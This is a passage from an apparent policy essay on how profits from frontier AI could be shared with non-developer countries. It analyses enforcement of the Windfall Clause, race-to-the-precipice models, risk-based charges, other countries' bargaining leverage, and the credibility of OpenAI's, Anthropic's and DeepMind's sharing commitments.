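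The company must also be unable to back out of the commitment. Courts generally enforce exchanges more readily than promises of gifts, so the distributor should promise something in return, such as publicising the company's donations. American courts can enforce some charitable pledges without an exchange, but California and New York require someone to have acted in reliance on the pledge.

Under Chinese company law, businesses must "bear social responsibilities", and the government encourages corporate giving. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this promising but stress that none of them is an expert on Chinese law. A scheme covering both developer nations would need a much more thorough analysis of that law.

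### Who should receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three bodies that could distribute the windfall. One is a fund whose expert managers would give grants to the projects that improve welfare most per dollar. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would finance teams that use AI for goals such as better health and infrastructure.

The trust fits best if the money is meant to compensate people for risk, because it would give everyone the same claim. Grants might do more good per dollar, but they would go where projects were cheapest and leave many people who bear the risk with nothing. The AI teams could end up buying services from the company that funds them. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a company count donated AI services towards its payment if a team asked for them, which again raises the problem of valuing access at list price.

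One of the paper's historical cases shows why the choice of recipient matters. Union Minière, a Belgian company, made huge profits from Congolese uranium while the United States was developing the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the company's profits, and the Congolese had no part in the decision.

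A company should not choose the recipients alone either. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, objects to versions that would let the chief executive direct the money, because an executive who expected to control a trillion-dollar charity would have another reason to want to win the AI race.

### Why a court might not enforce the promise

John Bridge, then a law student, set out the most detailed legal objection in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. It concerns English law, but Bridge expects similar difficulties in other common law countries. He argues that if a company broke its commitment, a distributor might get neither of two remedies. English courts normally award damages that put the other side where it would have been if the company had kept the contract. They can instead order the company to do what it promised, which lawyers call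 specific performance.

If the company breaks the contract shortly before its profits arrive, the distributor has lost only a chance of future payments. A court ignores such a chance if it considers it "remote speculation", and a judge may well think this of a claim that one company is about to earn more than 1% of world output. The distributor would also need the company's internal records to prove its case. The court might refuse to order the company to perform the contract, either because the promise is to pay money, which damages can usually replace, or because the company has already sold its technology to an honest buyer.

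In Bridge's example, a large shareholder privately believes that one part of the company will soon produce a windfall. The shareholder has the company sell that part to a buyer that has not signed the Clause, in return for shares in the buyer. The company then gives those shares to its own shareholders. If that part was sold for $50 billion and later earned $2.36 trillion a year, the original shareholders would still get the profits, and the distributor would lose $247 billion a year.

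O'Keefe and colleagues had argued that such a sale would be bad business because the Clause applies to the sale price, which counts as profit, so shareholders lose out unless the buyer pays at least the full value of the business. This argument works if the price reflects what the business will earn, but it fails in Bridge's example, where outsiders don't know what the shareholder knows, so the price is low, and the shareholder keeps a stake in the buyer. Bridge adds that a national government might pay a very large sum for such technology because it minds waiting for the returns less than a company does.

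Several changes to the contract could help. The parties could agree in advance that a windfall is a realistic possibility, but Bridge thinks a court might strike that agreement down as a penalty. Or they could ask a panel of experts to set the damages, though Bridge thinks the company would insist on putting sceptics on the panel. A promise to issue a special class of shares might be easier to enforce than a promise of money, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something that nobody can buy elsewhere.

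Shares might also make it easier for a signatory to raise capital. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that new investors could receive shares with a better claim on profits than the distributor's, so that the Clause doesn't deter them. A designer should limit such shares, because each new issue would put more claims ahead of the foreign beneficiaries'.

Bridge acknowledges that the problem is much smaller once the profits exist. A judge can't call a windfall speculative if it appears in the company's accounts, and the distributor could sue for the unpaid amount. The main danger is therefore that the technology leaves the company before it makes money.

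Even then, the company could afford a long fight. In 2020 the AI researcher Jan Leike pointed out that the drafters might spend $10 million on a contract that a company would later have a $10 trillion incentive to escape (*Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*). He could find no court case with a comparable imbalance. In Britain's "McLibel" case, McDonald's allegedly spent millions against two campaigners who had about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one.

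In Leike's example, a company earns $11 trillion, and the $10 trillion at stake matches Bostrom's version, in which everything above $1 trillion goes to humanity. Under the illustrative brackets, the same company would owe about $2 trillion at today's output, which is still far more than any drafting budget. A commenter replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, because once the best lawyers have made the best arguments, the result depends on the evidence and the judge. I find this persuasive for a dispute over a clear debt, but less reassuring if the company can use its money to change the law. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a company this powerful might bribe or threaten officials.

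### Drafting choices that decide whether foreigners benefit

A company could comply with a badly written Clause and still send almost nothing abroad. The table lists five ways this could happen. The suggested terms combine ideas from O'Keefe and colleagues with my own.

| Drafting choice | How foreigners could lose | How it would show | A term that would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which companies count | A sister company that never signed collects the profits | The group's sales rise while the signatory's profit stalls | Bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits |
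| Taxes | A new AI tax at home replaces the payment | Payments fall in the year the tax starts | Credit only the part of a tax that goes abroad |
| Definition of profit | Heavy spending keeps profit below the threshold | The company's market value soars while its profit doesn't | Set a minimum payment based on market value |
| Change of control | An unbound buyer acquires the best AI systems | A new company appears with many of the same shareholders | Require any buyer or exclusive licensee to sign first |
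| Who can sue | The distributor doesn't dare to sue, or doesn't want to | Payments arrive late and nobody goes to court | Let recipient governments and independent groups sue at the company's expense |

A new tax could undo the scheme without anyone breaking the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a well-designed, broadly legitimate global tax could replace the Clause, with an independent body deciding whether a particular tax qualifies. If a contract instead let the company deduct any tax from what it owed, a new 10% levy on a profit of $2.36 trillion would raise $236 billion for the developer nation and cut the distributor's $247 billion to about $11 billion. The company would pay the same total, but nearly all of it would stay in the developer nation. A legislature could also ban payments to foreigners, and no contract between a company and a distributor can prevent that.

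Profit is hard to define for this purpose because some of the spending that reduces it is useful. A company that spends its income on research may be building a better business, and a Clause that penalized this would put signatories at a disadvantage. The Clause could use market value instead, which is harder to push down without upsetting shareholders, but a company could then owe money in a year when it makes no profit. Paying in shares would solve that problem, since the company would not need cash.

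The right to sue deserves the most attention from non-developer countries. If the distributor is an American charity, usually only a state's attorney general can sue its managers for misusing the money. A family in Ghana would depend on an American official it can't vote for. O'Keefe and colleagues point to legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal that a charity's founding documents give an outside party the right to monitor and sue its managers. The same party should have to approve any change to the Clause, because the company and the distributor could otherwise agree to weaken it.

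### What has happened to the idea since

The Windfall Trust, which took its name from the proposal, began as a plan for the fund itself but has since moved away from it. In *Windfall Trust*, a recorded Foresight Institute talk, Anna Yelizarova presented a trust that would hold assets for all of humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest people first. The organisation now describes itself as a nonprofit that guides society through the economic transition to AI. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policy proposals aimed mainly at national governments.

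Yelizarova argues in *The Missing Institution* that the original Clause is probably insufficient because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. Yelizarova still wants a global dividend, but suggests funding it in other ways, including taxes and shares in AI companies. Companies that replace many workers with AI could also be required to pay into an international fund to keep their access to advanced models. This would draw on profits that a contract with AI developers doesn't cover, but it would work only if all the developers enforced it, since a customer could otherwise switch to one that didn't.

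Yelizarova also compares two existing dividends. Alaska can reduce the yearly payment residents receive from its oil wealth when the state's budget is tight. But tribal law protects the entitlement of Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians members to payments from casino revenue. Foreign beneficiaries of an AI fund would need at least that much protection.

No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's capped-profit structure, which limited what its investors could earn. OpenAI's nonprofit arm planned to spend $1 billion in 2026 on causes such as protection against biological threats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). That is more than Alphabet or Nvidia would have to pay under a Windfall Clause on a profit of $200 billion, but the nonprofit decides each year how much to give and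 to whom, so people in other countries have no claim to the money.

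## Making the payment depend on the risk taken

Under a Windfall Clause, a company that earned a trillion dollars with a safe system would owe the same as one that earned it by risking everyone's lives. The clause could still make developers more careful, because having to share the profits gives them less reason to race. In researchers' models, this effect can be strong, weak or even harmful, depending on who receives the transfer and what form it takes. A scheme could instead charge developers according to the risk they create, but someone would then have to estimate that risk.

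### How racing reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models firms racing to build transformative AI. Each firm's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum, μ. The firm then chooses its safety, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety takes time, so a firm's score is its capability minus its safety. The firm with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Bova and colleagues restate this model and then add a Windfall Clause.

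Enmity, e, measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At e = 0 the firm doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser.

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e = 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the other firm could win with any safety below 0.4. It would do so because winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to it, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.4, where the other firm no longer gains by overtaking it, and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a race is most dangerous when the firms are close and hostile.

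Bova and colleagues' main case has two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. Averaged over all the capabilities the firms might have, the chance of disaster is about 23%.

All of this risk comes from rivalry. A firm with no competitors would choose complete safety, since it could take its time and still win. The developer nation in the earlier calculations had no competitor but still took too much risk, because it ignored losses abroad. A real developer nation probably has rivals and also ignores losses abroad, and ending the race would solve only the first problem.

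### Adding a Windfall Clause to the race

Bova and colleagues describe a clause with two numbers. The pledged share, τ, is the part of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, d, measures how bad a firm considers it for the prize to go to the chosen causes, again compared with a disaster. A clause leaves the winner with less, and it gives the losers something they may prefer to a rival's profits. The firms then act as if their enmity were:

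e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

If the firms pledge everything, this is zero, so nobody gains by cutting corners and the risk of disaster disappears. As an illustration, the table applies the paper's equations to the main case, for causes that the firms like (d = 0.3) and dislike (d = 0.6).

| Pledged share | Disaster risk, d = 0.3 | Firm's expected payoff, d = 0.3 | Disaster risk, d = 0.6 | Firm's expected payoff, d = 0.6 |
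| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.59 | 21% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.62 | 17% | 0.48 |
| 75% | 8% | 0.66 | 11% | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.70 | 0% | 0.40 |

Firms gain by pledging all their profits if they regard donating them as at most about 0.4 times as bad as a disaster, because the extra safety is then worth more to them than the profits they give up. A pledge of 20%, slightly more than the illustrative Windfall Clause would take from a company earning a tenth of world output, lowers the risk by only three percentage points.

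Firms have more reason to sign a clause when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the risk without a clause rises to 45%, and the highest donation enmity at which firms would pledge everything rises to 0.67. They would then sign even if they would rather see a rival win than give the money away.

The model also gives a reason to pay countries outside the race. An American government would resent sending AI profits to China but might not much mind paying for clinics in Ghana, and a Chinese government might feel the same way. If neither side resents the recipients, donation enmity is low and both are more likely to agree.

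The result depends on every competitor signing. Bova and colleagues' clause takes effect only once all competitors have signed, like a crowdfunding campaign that collects no money until it reaches its target. Without such a rule, investors might prefer companies that can keep all their profits, a concern O'Keefe and colleagues accept as valid. Each competitor must also trust the winner to pay.

Bova and colleagues are optimistic that firms would stick with an early pledge, because they would often agree to a similar one after learning who was ahead. But a leader with a big enough lead is already completely safe, so a clause would cost it money with no benefit. In the main case this happens in 56% of races. If both firms had pledged everything and d = 0.3, the leader would be better off without the clause in about 68% of races. The firm that owes the money would therefore usually want to get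 out of the pledge.

Non-developer countries aren't players in this model. They can't refuse the risk, and their losses don't appear in anyone's payoff. The model can show that a pledge makes a race safer, but not whether the recipients would consider the remaining risk acceptable.

### Who should receive the money

The benefit can vanish if the winner controls the donations. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks agrees with a commenter's example in which a chief executive owns 10% of a company. Without a clause, the executive gets 10% of the profits. With a clause that gives away half, the executive gets 5% and decides how to spend another 50% on charity. Many politically active executives would prefer that. The clause would also make losing worse for executives at rival companies, because they would earn less from the winner's shares, which they probably own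 through ordinary investment funds.

If the winning company chose who received its donations, then in Bova and colleagues' terms it would value them as its own prize and the losers would dislike them as much as its profits, so enmity would not fall. Larks suggests fixing the same beneficiaries for every company in advance. Governments need a similar rule, because a developer nation that could reward its allies with AI profits would have another reason to win. A formula based on population would prevent it from choosing the recipients.

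Tan considers sharing with the rival instead. If the winner would otherwise take everything, the loser's share has to be at least:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

Here π is the chance that the AI is safe, D is each player's loss from a catastrophe, and I is the cost of building the system. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the loser needs 8% of the prize if D equals I, 33% if D is ten times I, and 48% if it is a hundred times I. A fixed share would therefore be too small for the most dangerous systems.

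If the money went to third countries instead of the rival, and the racers placed no value on it, the share would have to be twice as large, or 67% instead of 33% in the middle case. This is because paying the rival makes winning less attractive and losing less painful, whereas paying third countries only does the former. The benchmark also leaves out third countries' own losses, and counting them would raise the share further. The benchmark is less favourable to paying third countries than Bova and colleagues' model, in which the racers may care about where the money goes. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a government that lost the race would place any value on benefits to third countries.

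The model by Roussel and colleagues doesn't include transfers, but it shows how much a consolation prize could help two states that are considering a pause. When the states are evenly matched and there is little technological uncertainty, both can keep to a pause in a winner-takes-all race if the harm from losing control of AI is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the loser would still get 30% of that value, the threshold falls to 0.8 times. Pausing while the other side races is justified only if the harm is much greater, at least 8.9 times the value of a safe win when the winner takes everything and 5.9 times when the loser gets 30%.

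### When shared technology backfires

Giving a country technology has less predictable effects than giving it money, because technology changes who can compete. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that can deploy a new technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. Deploying a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win the race, but also raises the chance of a disaster that hurts both states.

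A state that is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to win by cutting corners, will be cautious, so helping it catch up would increase the shared risk. Helping a very hostile state that is fairly close behind would reduce the risk, because that state will otherwise cut corners to win. On this view, a large shipment of chips to a friendly country near the frontier could be more dangerous than the same shipment to a bitter rival, though few governments would choose their customers on that basis.

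Sharing safety research can also backfire, through what Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. If a new technique makes a powerful system less likely to fail, a state that had been holding the system back may decide to use it. A small improvement in safety can then increase the total risk, although a large enough one reduces it. The improvement needed to reduce the risk is larger when the states are less hostile, because they were already more careful.

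In this model, more hostility never reduces the risk and often increases it. A transfer that reduces hostility by making losing less frightening therefore lowers the risk more reliably than one that narrows the technological gap.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A technology leader could pay a rival not to race. Stafford and Trager (2022) explain why the deal might collapse in *The IAEA Solution*, also a preliminary draft. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the rival can no longer catch up. The rival can foresee this and so refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the rival can take the money and race anyway.

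They propose instead that the leader share some of its discoveries while the follower gives up the most dangerous line of research. The shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a continuing reason to comply. Both sides also save money by not duplicating discoveries, and the follower can avoid the leader's mistakes. The bargain resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. In the model, the bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

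Whether the leader and another country can agree that the country won't compete depends on how far behind the country is. If small advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the country not to compete only if it is far enough behind. If small advances and winning the race are both valuable, the country has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Under some conditions, the country must be neither too far behind nor too close.

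This mechanism could help a country such as France, or China in its dealings with the United States, but not Malawi, which can't threaten to race. The countries that a leading nation has the least self-interest in paying are also the ones that most need some other guarantee of payment.

### Comparing a profit share, a safety condition and a charge

A scheme could take a fixed share of profits, make valuable access depend on safety rules, or charge more for riskier systems. The illustrative table compares schemes using the earlier square-root example and ignores rivalry. The world's expected gain is 200√r, where r is the risk of catastrophe. In a catastrophe, the developer nation loses 250 units and other countries lose 750. The last three columns show each party's expected gain minus its expected loss.

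| Scheme | Risk the developer nation chooses | Payment to other countries | Developer nation | Other countries | Whole world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16% | 0 | 40.0 | −120.0 | −80.0 |
| 20% of the gain | 10.2% | 12.8 | 25.6 | −64.0 | −38.4 |
| 75% of the gain | 1% | 15.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Access to markets only if risk is 1% or less | 1% | 0 | 17.5 | −7.5 | 10.0 |
| Charge of 7.5 units per percentage point of risk | 1% | 7.5 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

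Under a profit share, the developers of two systems that earn the same amount owe the same payment, even if one system is ten times as dangerous. In this example, the 75% share works because it equals the other countries' share of the losses and because the only way to earn more is to take more risk.

A safety condition can limit the danger without any payment, but only if it applies to the developer. Many proposals for strategic sharing place conditions on the recipients instead. For example, the United States could let allies use its best models under supervision, in return for help stopping the spread of AI weapons. That might make the allies safer partners, but it would not make an American laboratory test its next model more carefully.

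Treaty proposals would bind the developers too. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international facility with the exclusive right to build advanced AI. Member countries would share the benefits equally, probably starting with medical and scientific discoveries. They would ban large training runs elsewhere and refuse to export AI chips, chip designs or manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The shared benefits and the export restrictions would both give countries a reason to join. Hausenloy and colleagues don't address whether governments would agree to such a treaty.

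Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a less drastic treaty. Any model trained with more than a threshold amount of computing power would face audits of the model and of the developer's security and internal management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The threshold is difficult to choose. The proposals they review set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range, and it would need frequent revision as training became more efficient.

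A condition also gives a developer no reason to reduce risk below the limit. If the limit is 1% and its system has a 1% risk, halving that risk would save the developer 3.75 units under the charge in the table, but nothing under the condition.

Such a charge is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued for making people pay for the harm they cause to others. It is the only one of these designs that charges for the harm itself. The developer nation already counts its own expected loss, and the charge makes it count everyone else's too. This achieves the same 1% risk as the 75% profit share while taking half as much money.

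A charge on risk also works better than a profit share for a country that expects to become much richer. In the earlier calculation with logarithmic utility, giving away 75% of the extra consumption left the preferred risk at about 5%. If the country instead pays twice its present consumption for every percentage point of risk, its preferred risk falls to 2.7%, although it gives up only a third of the gain. With γ = 2, the profit share doubled the preferred risk to 1.4%, while the charge leaves it at about 0.7%.

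One disadvantage of the charge compared with the 75% share is that it gives other countries no financial reason to press for a safer programme. It compensates them exactly for the risk, so they would accept the programme but would neither gain nor lose if the risk changed. If the charge were even slightly too high, they would gain from an increase in risk.

### Charging for a risk that experts dispute

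The charge works well in the example because everyone knows the risk. If assessors consistently reported half the true risk, the developer nation would pay half as much as it should and choose a risk of 2.6%. If they reported a tenth, it would choose 9.5%. If they reported ten times the true risk, it would cut the risk to 0.02%, and the world would lose almost 90% of the gain it would have had at the optimum.

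Real estimates differ at least this much. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, but note that median forecasts of extinction are often around 5%. They also cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. These figures are for advanced AI as a whole. It is harder to estimate how much one more model adds to the danger, and a treaty's members would have to do that before charging anyone.

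Tests of AI systems don't establish how much risk a developer is taking. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes to the wording of a test can greatly change the result, and that nobody can anticipate every way a system might cause harm. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute, which says its tests can't certify that a system is safe. A developer would also have a reason to hide evidence of danger, since that evidence would increase what it owes.

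One solution is to start with a high charge and let the developer earn reductions. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that fits this approach. A model that can't answer difficult biology questions probably can't help someone make a biological weapon, but one that can answer them still may not be much help to a beginner. Poor results are therefore better evidence for a discount than good results are for a surcharge. Auditors could also give discounts for things they can check directly, such as strong security, and charge the full rate to any developer that refuses an inspection.

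The charge would then be for failing to show that a system is safe, rather than for the true risk. Tan similarly proposes that a developer place money with an independent custodian before deploying a system. The developer would get the money back after a safe deployment, but lose it if it deployed the system without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. Taking the money in advance avoids having to collect a debt after extinction.

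The size of the deposit is a bigger difficulty. In Tan's model, the deposit has to equal the loss to both players, including the developer's own loss, which doesn't restrain the developer in a race. Counting losses to the rest of the world would make the deposit larger still. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but finds that a smaller sum would still make developers wait longer.

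Developers' ability to pay also limits a charge paid in advance. By the earlier estimate, compensating all non-developer countries for a 1% risk could cost up to $170 trillion. At that rate, even a 0.01% risk would cost $1.7 trillion, more than any company has ever earned in a year. A realistic charge would therefore cover only a small part of the expected harm, but it would still reward safer choices. A cap on the total risk could guard against the rest. The cap requires agreement that some programmes are too dangerous to allow, but not an exact price.

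### What other countries can offer or withhold

In the example, the developer nation gets 40 units if it makes no agreement. The 1% limit would reduce that by 22.5 units, the charge by 30 and the 75% profit share by 37.5. It would agree only if other countries could offer or take away something worth as much as it would lose.

The most widely held form of leverage among other countries is access to their markets. Suppose that the developer nation loses a fixed part of its gain if they refuse to buy its AI. It would accept the 1% limit if those sales provided at least 34% of its gain, the charge if they provided at least 50%, and the profit share if they provided at least 75%. Countries other than the United States and China produce more than half of world output, so the first figure is plausible if nearly all of them act together. A boycott would also deprive them of useful products, a loss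 that is absent from the example because the developer nation captures the whole gain there. In practice, a hospital that relied on a foreign model would object, and each government would be tempted to leave the boycott to others.

A few countries control parts of the chip supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and factories in Taiwan make most of the leading AI chips. This gives these countries more leverage than access to their markets would, because a developer can't quickly replace the suppliers. But the leverage is dangerous to use. Taiwan, for example, depends on the United States for its defence and would be reluctant to cut off American companies over a safety rule.

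Countries can also offer to help enforce export controls. The United States needs its allies' cooperation to keep advanced chips from China, and could agree to safety rules in return. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful. Stafford and colleagues found, however, that a hostile country that falls behind but can still win may take more risks, so it would be safer to combine the controls with a promise that China would share in the gains.

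Some countries can promise not to build frontier systems of their own. In the race model, the risk of disaster is 23% with two competitors and 45% with five, so such a promise could be worth a lot to the existing developers, though it means little from a country that could never have competed. Hausenloy and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by the computing researcher Lennart Heim that probably about 30 actors could gather enough chips to train a leading model. Countries that host the actors not yet building frontier systems would give up a real opportunity by making this promise, and could ask for more than money in return, such as a vote on when to release new systems.

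Most of this leverage belongs to fairly rich countries, which could use it to make deals for themselves. For example, the Netherlands could trade its help with export controls for better access to American models, and Malawi would get nothing. Poor countries would do better in a coalition that agreed on a payment formula before its strongest members negotiated. Those members have some reason to accept this, because a boycott works only if most buyers join it. Developer nations could try to break up the coalition by offering some members separate deals, so the agreement should require any member that accepts one to share the proceeds under the same formula.

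## Checking whether AI companies keep promises to share

A coalition that won a good payment formula would still have to wait years for most of the money. Under the illustrative Windfall Clause, a company whose yearly profit was 2% of world output would owe $247 billion, and one whose profit was 20%, or $23.6 trillion, would owe $8 trillion. The promise to share would be hardest to keep when it was worth most, because the larger company would gain far more by refusing to pay and could spend far more on lawyers and lobbyists. Ordinary debtors pay partly because they will want to borrow again, but a company with profits that large would not need to borrow.

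Growing richer can also make giving easier. With γ = 2, giving up half of a 50-fold income reduces a country's welfare only one twenty-fifth as much as giving up half of a doubled income. That helps if a cautious public makes the decision. But a company that wants as many dollars as possible would mind losing $8 trillion about 32 times as much as losing $247 billion.

### Discounting a promise that might be broken

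The formula for acceptable risk can include this doubt. As an illustration, let q be the promise's **credibility**, the probability that the payer keeps it when it falls due. Assume that a broken promise leaves the recipient's consumption where it was. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk becomes:

δ* = q ln G / (v + q ln G)

To accept a risk δ, a country must therefore receive a promise to multiply its consumption by at least:

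G = e^(vδ / (q(1 − δ)))

With γ = 2, the minimum is:

G = 1 / (1 − vδ / (q(1 − δ)))

The table shows the promised rise in consumption that would justify a 5% risk if v = 6.

| Credibility (q) | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37% | 46% |
| 0.75 | 52% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 171% |
| 0.25 | 254% | impossible |

If γ = 2 and q is below about 0.32, no promise is large enough, because the recipient counts only a fraction q of a gain that is itself bounded.

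A smaller promise that is certain to be kept costs less than a larger, doubtful one of equal value to the recipient. With logarithmic utility, a certain 37% rise is worth as much to the recipient as a 50% chance of an 88% rise, but the uncertain rise costs the payer 44% on average rather than 37%. Raising the offer may also make it less believable. If a country thought a promised 37% rise had an 80% chance of being delivered, but a promised 254% rise had only a 20% chance, it would accept a catastrophe risk of about 4% in return for either.

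The risk a developer nation prefers also depends on whether it expects to keep its promise. In the square-root example, a sharing rate of 75% brings the nation's preferred risk down to the global optimum of 1%. If the nation privately expects to pay only half the time, it will act as if the rate were 37.5% and prefer a risk of 6.25%. The other countries would then be 28 units worse off on average, instead of 7.5 units better off. If they believed the promise and expected a 1% risk, they would support a programme that harmed them.

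### Six questions to ask about a promise

Nobody can measure q directly, but the terms of a commitment and the payments made under it give some idea. A designer could ask:

- Who is bound? A subsidiary's promise may not cover profits that its parent company or a later buyer earns.
- Who can enforce it? The best enforcer gains from the payment and can afford a long lawsuit.
- Who can amend it? If the payer can change the terms alone, it can cancel the promise without breaking it.
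- When does payment start? A company that pays small sums early builds a record that others can check.
- Who benefits? "Humanity" can't sue, and nobody can work out what one member of it is owed.
- Does it name people in other countries? If not, the payer can spend everything at home and still comply.

Several moderate weaknesses can together make a promise very doubtful. Suppose money arrives only if the company is still bound, nobody has weakened the terms, a court would enforce them and the home government lets the payment leave the country. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of payment, q, is 41%. A 5% risk would then require a promised rise of 116% with logarithmic utility, or 337% with γ = 2.

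The next table applies the questions to five commitments. OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in 2018. It adopted a profit cap in 2019, which it replaced in 2025 with a large shareholding for its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic has a trust that elects directors, and its founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, has a mission statement.

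| Question | OpenAI Charter | OpenAI profit cap | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust and pledges | Google DeepMind's mission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is bound? | OpenAI | OpenAI and investors who signed | OpenAI and its Foundation | The company, and each founder personally | Nobody, legally |
| Who can enforce it? | Nobody named | The nonprofit's board | Two state attorneys general | The trust, by choosing directors; nobody for the pledges | Nobody |
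| Who can amend it? | OpenAI | OpenAI and its investors | OpenAI, with the Foundation's approval for major changes | A large majority of shareholders; each founder | Google |
| When does payment start? | No date | When investors reach their caps | Grants have begun; no date for most of the money | No date | No payment promised |
| Who benefits? | "All of humanity" | The nonprofit | Causes the Foundation chooses | Causes the founders choose | "Humanity" |
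| Are foreigners named? | No | No | No, but Californians are | No | No |

In its Charter, OpenAI commits to using any influence it gains over artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for the benefit of all", and says its primary duty is to humanity. The Charter doesn't specify an amount to share, so a company could claim to have met this standard by selling a useful chatbot everywhere, even if nearly all the profit stayed in California.

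OpenAI's aims were once slightly more specific. Fortune (2026) found that the company's 2016 and 2017 tax filings included the aim to distribute AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. Its present mission, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", doesn't mention distribution. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had also removed the word "safely" by the filing for 2024. According to index.vn, the principles OpenAI issued in 2026 contain fewer commitments by the company and more suggestions for others, such as that governments should consider new economic structures.

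### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a company that outsiders could invest in (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower caps for later rounds. Anything above the caps would belong to OpenAI's nonprofit. Only board members with no financial stake could vote on payouts to investors.

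Investors who had reached their caps would have gained nothing from a more profitable but riskier system. In this respect the cap resembled the threshold in the earlier calculation, which lowered the risk that the developer nation preferred even when a simple profit share did not.

But the cap was easy to change. OpenAI negotiated it separately with each investor and announced in 2019 that it might update the structure "as the world changes". *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online analysis, cites 2023 reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, an increase OpenAI had not acknowledged. If that increase compounded, the limit on the $10 million investment would reach $6.2 billion after ten years and $38 billion after 20. The nonprofit could therefore receive much less without anyone breaking a promise.

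OpenAI then removed the cap. When it announced its restructuring, it argued that making its services available to everyone would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually cost trillions. On this view, more investment was a way of sharing, because the company had too little computing power to meet demand. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) also accused its strongest critics, including Elon Musk, of spreading a false story in order to profit if it failed.

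The argument about capital is reasonable, since a company that can't raise money may never earn a windfall to share. But investors presumably cared about the cap because they saw some chance that their returns would exceed it, and that is when the nonprofit's claim would have been worth most.

### What replaced the cap

Bret Taylor, chair of OpenAI's board, announced the company's new structure in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The Foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion. Microsoft, an early investor, got 27%, according to Fortune (2025). Neowin reported that the Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

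How well the Foundation did from the exchange depends on how much OpenAI earns. As a simplified example, assume that investors' caps would have added up to $1 trillion, leaving aside later share issues and the extra shares. If OpenAI produced $1 trillion for its owners, the Foundation would get nothing under the cap and $260 billion with its stake. If OpenAI produced $10 trillion, the Foundation would get $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion with its stake. The Foundation would get the same amount either way if OpenAI produced about $1.35 trillion. The recapitalisation therefore gave the Foundation more in the ordinary cases and less in the extreme ones, which are the cases that worry countries without frontier AI.

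The critics' campaign, Not For Private Gain, brought together legal and AI policy groups. *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's founding documents committed it to benefiting humanity rather than to private gain, and that removing the nonprofit's control would violate its duty to the public. A follow-up letter compared the existing safeguards with OpenAI's revised plan. Under the old structure, any AGI OpenAI developed would have belonged to the nonprofit, and the campaign expected the new structure to end that by default. Tech Policy Press noted that the company's duty to the nonprofit's mission had previously come before any commercial interest.

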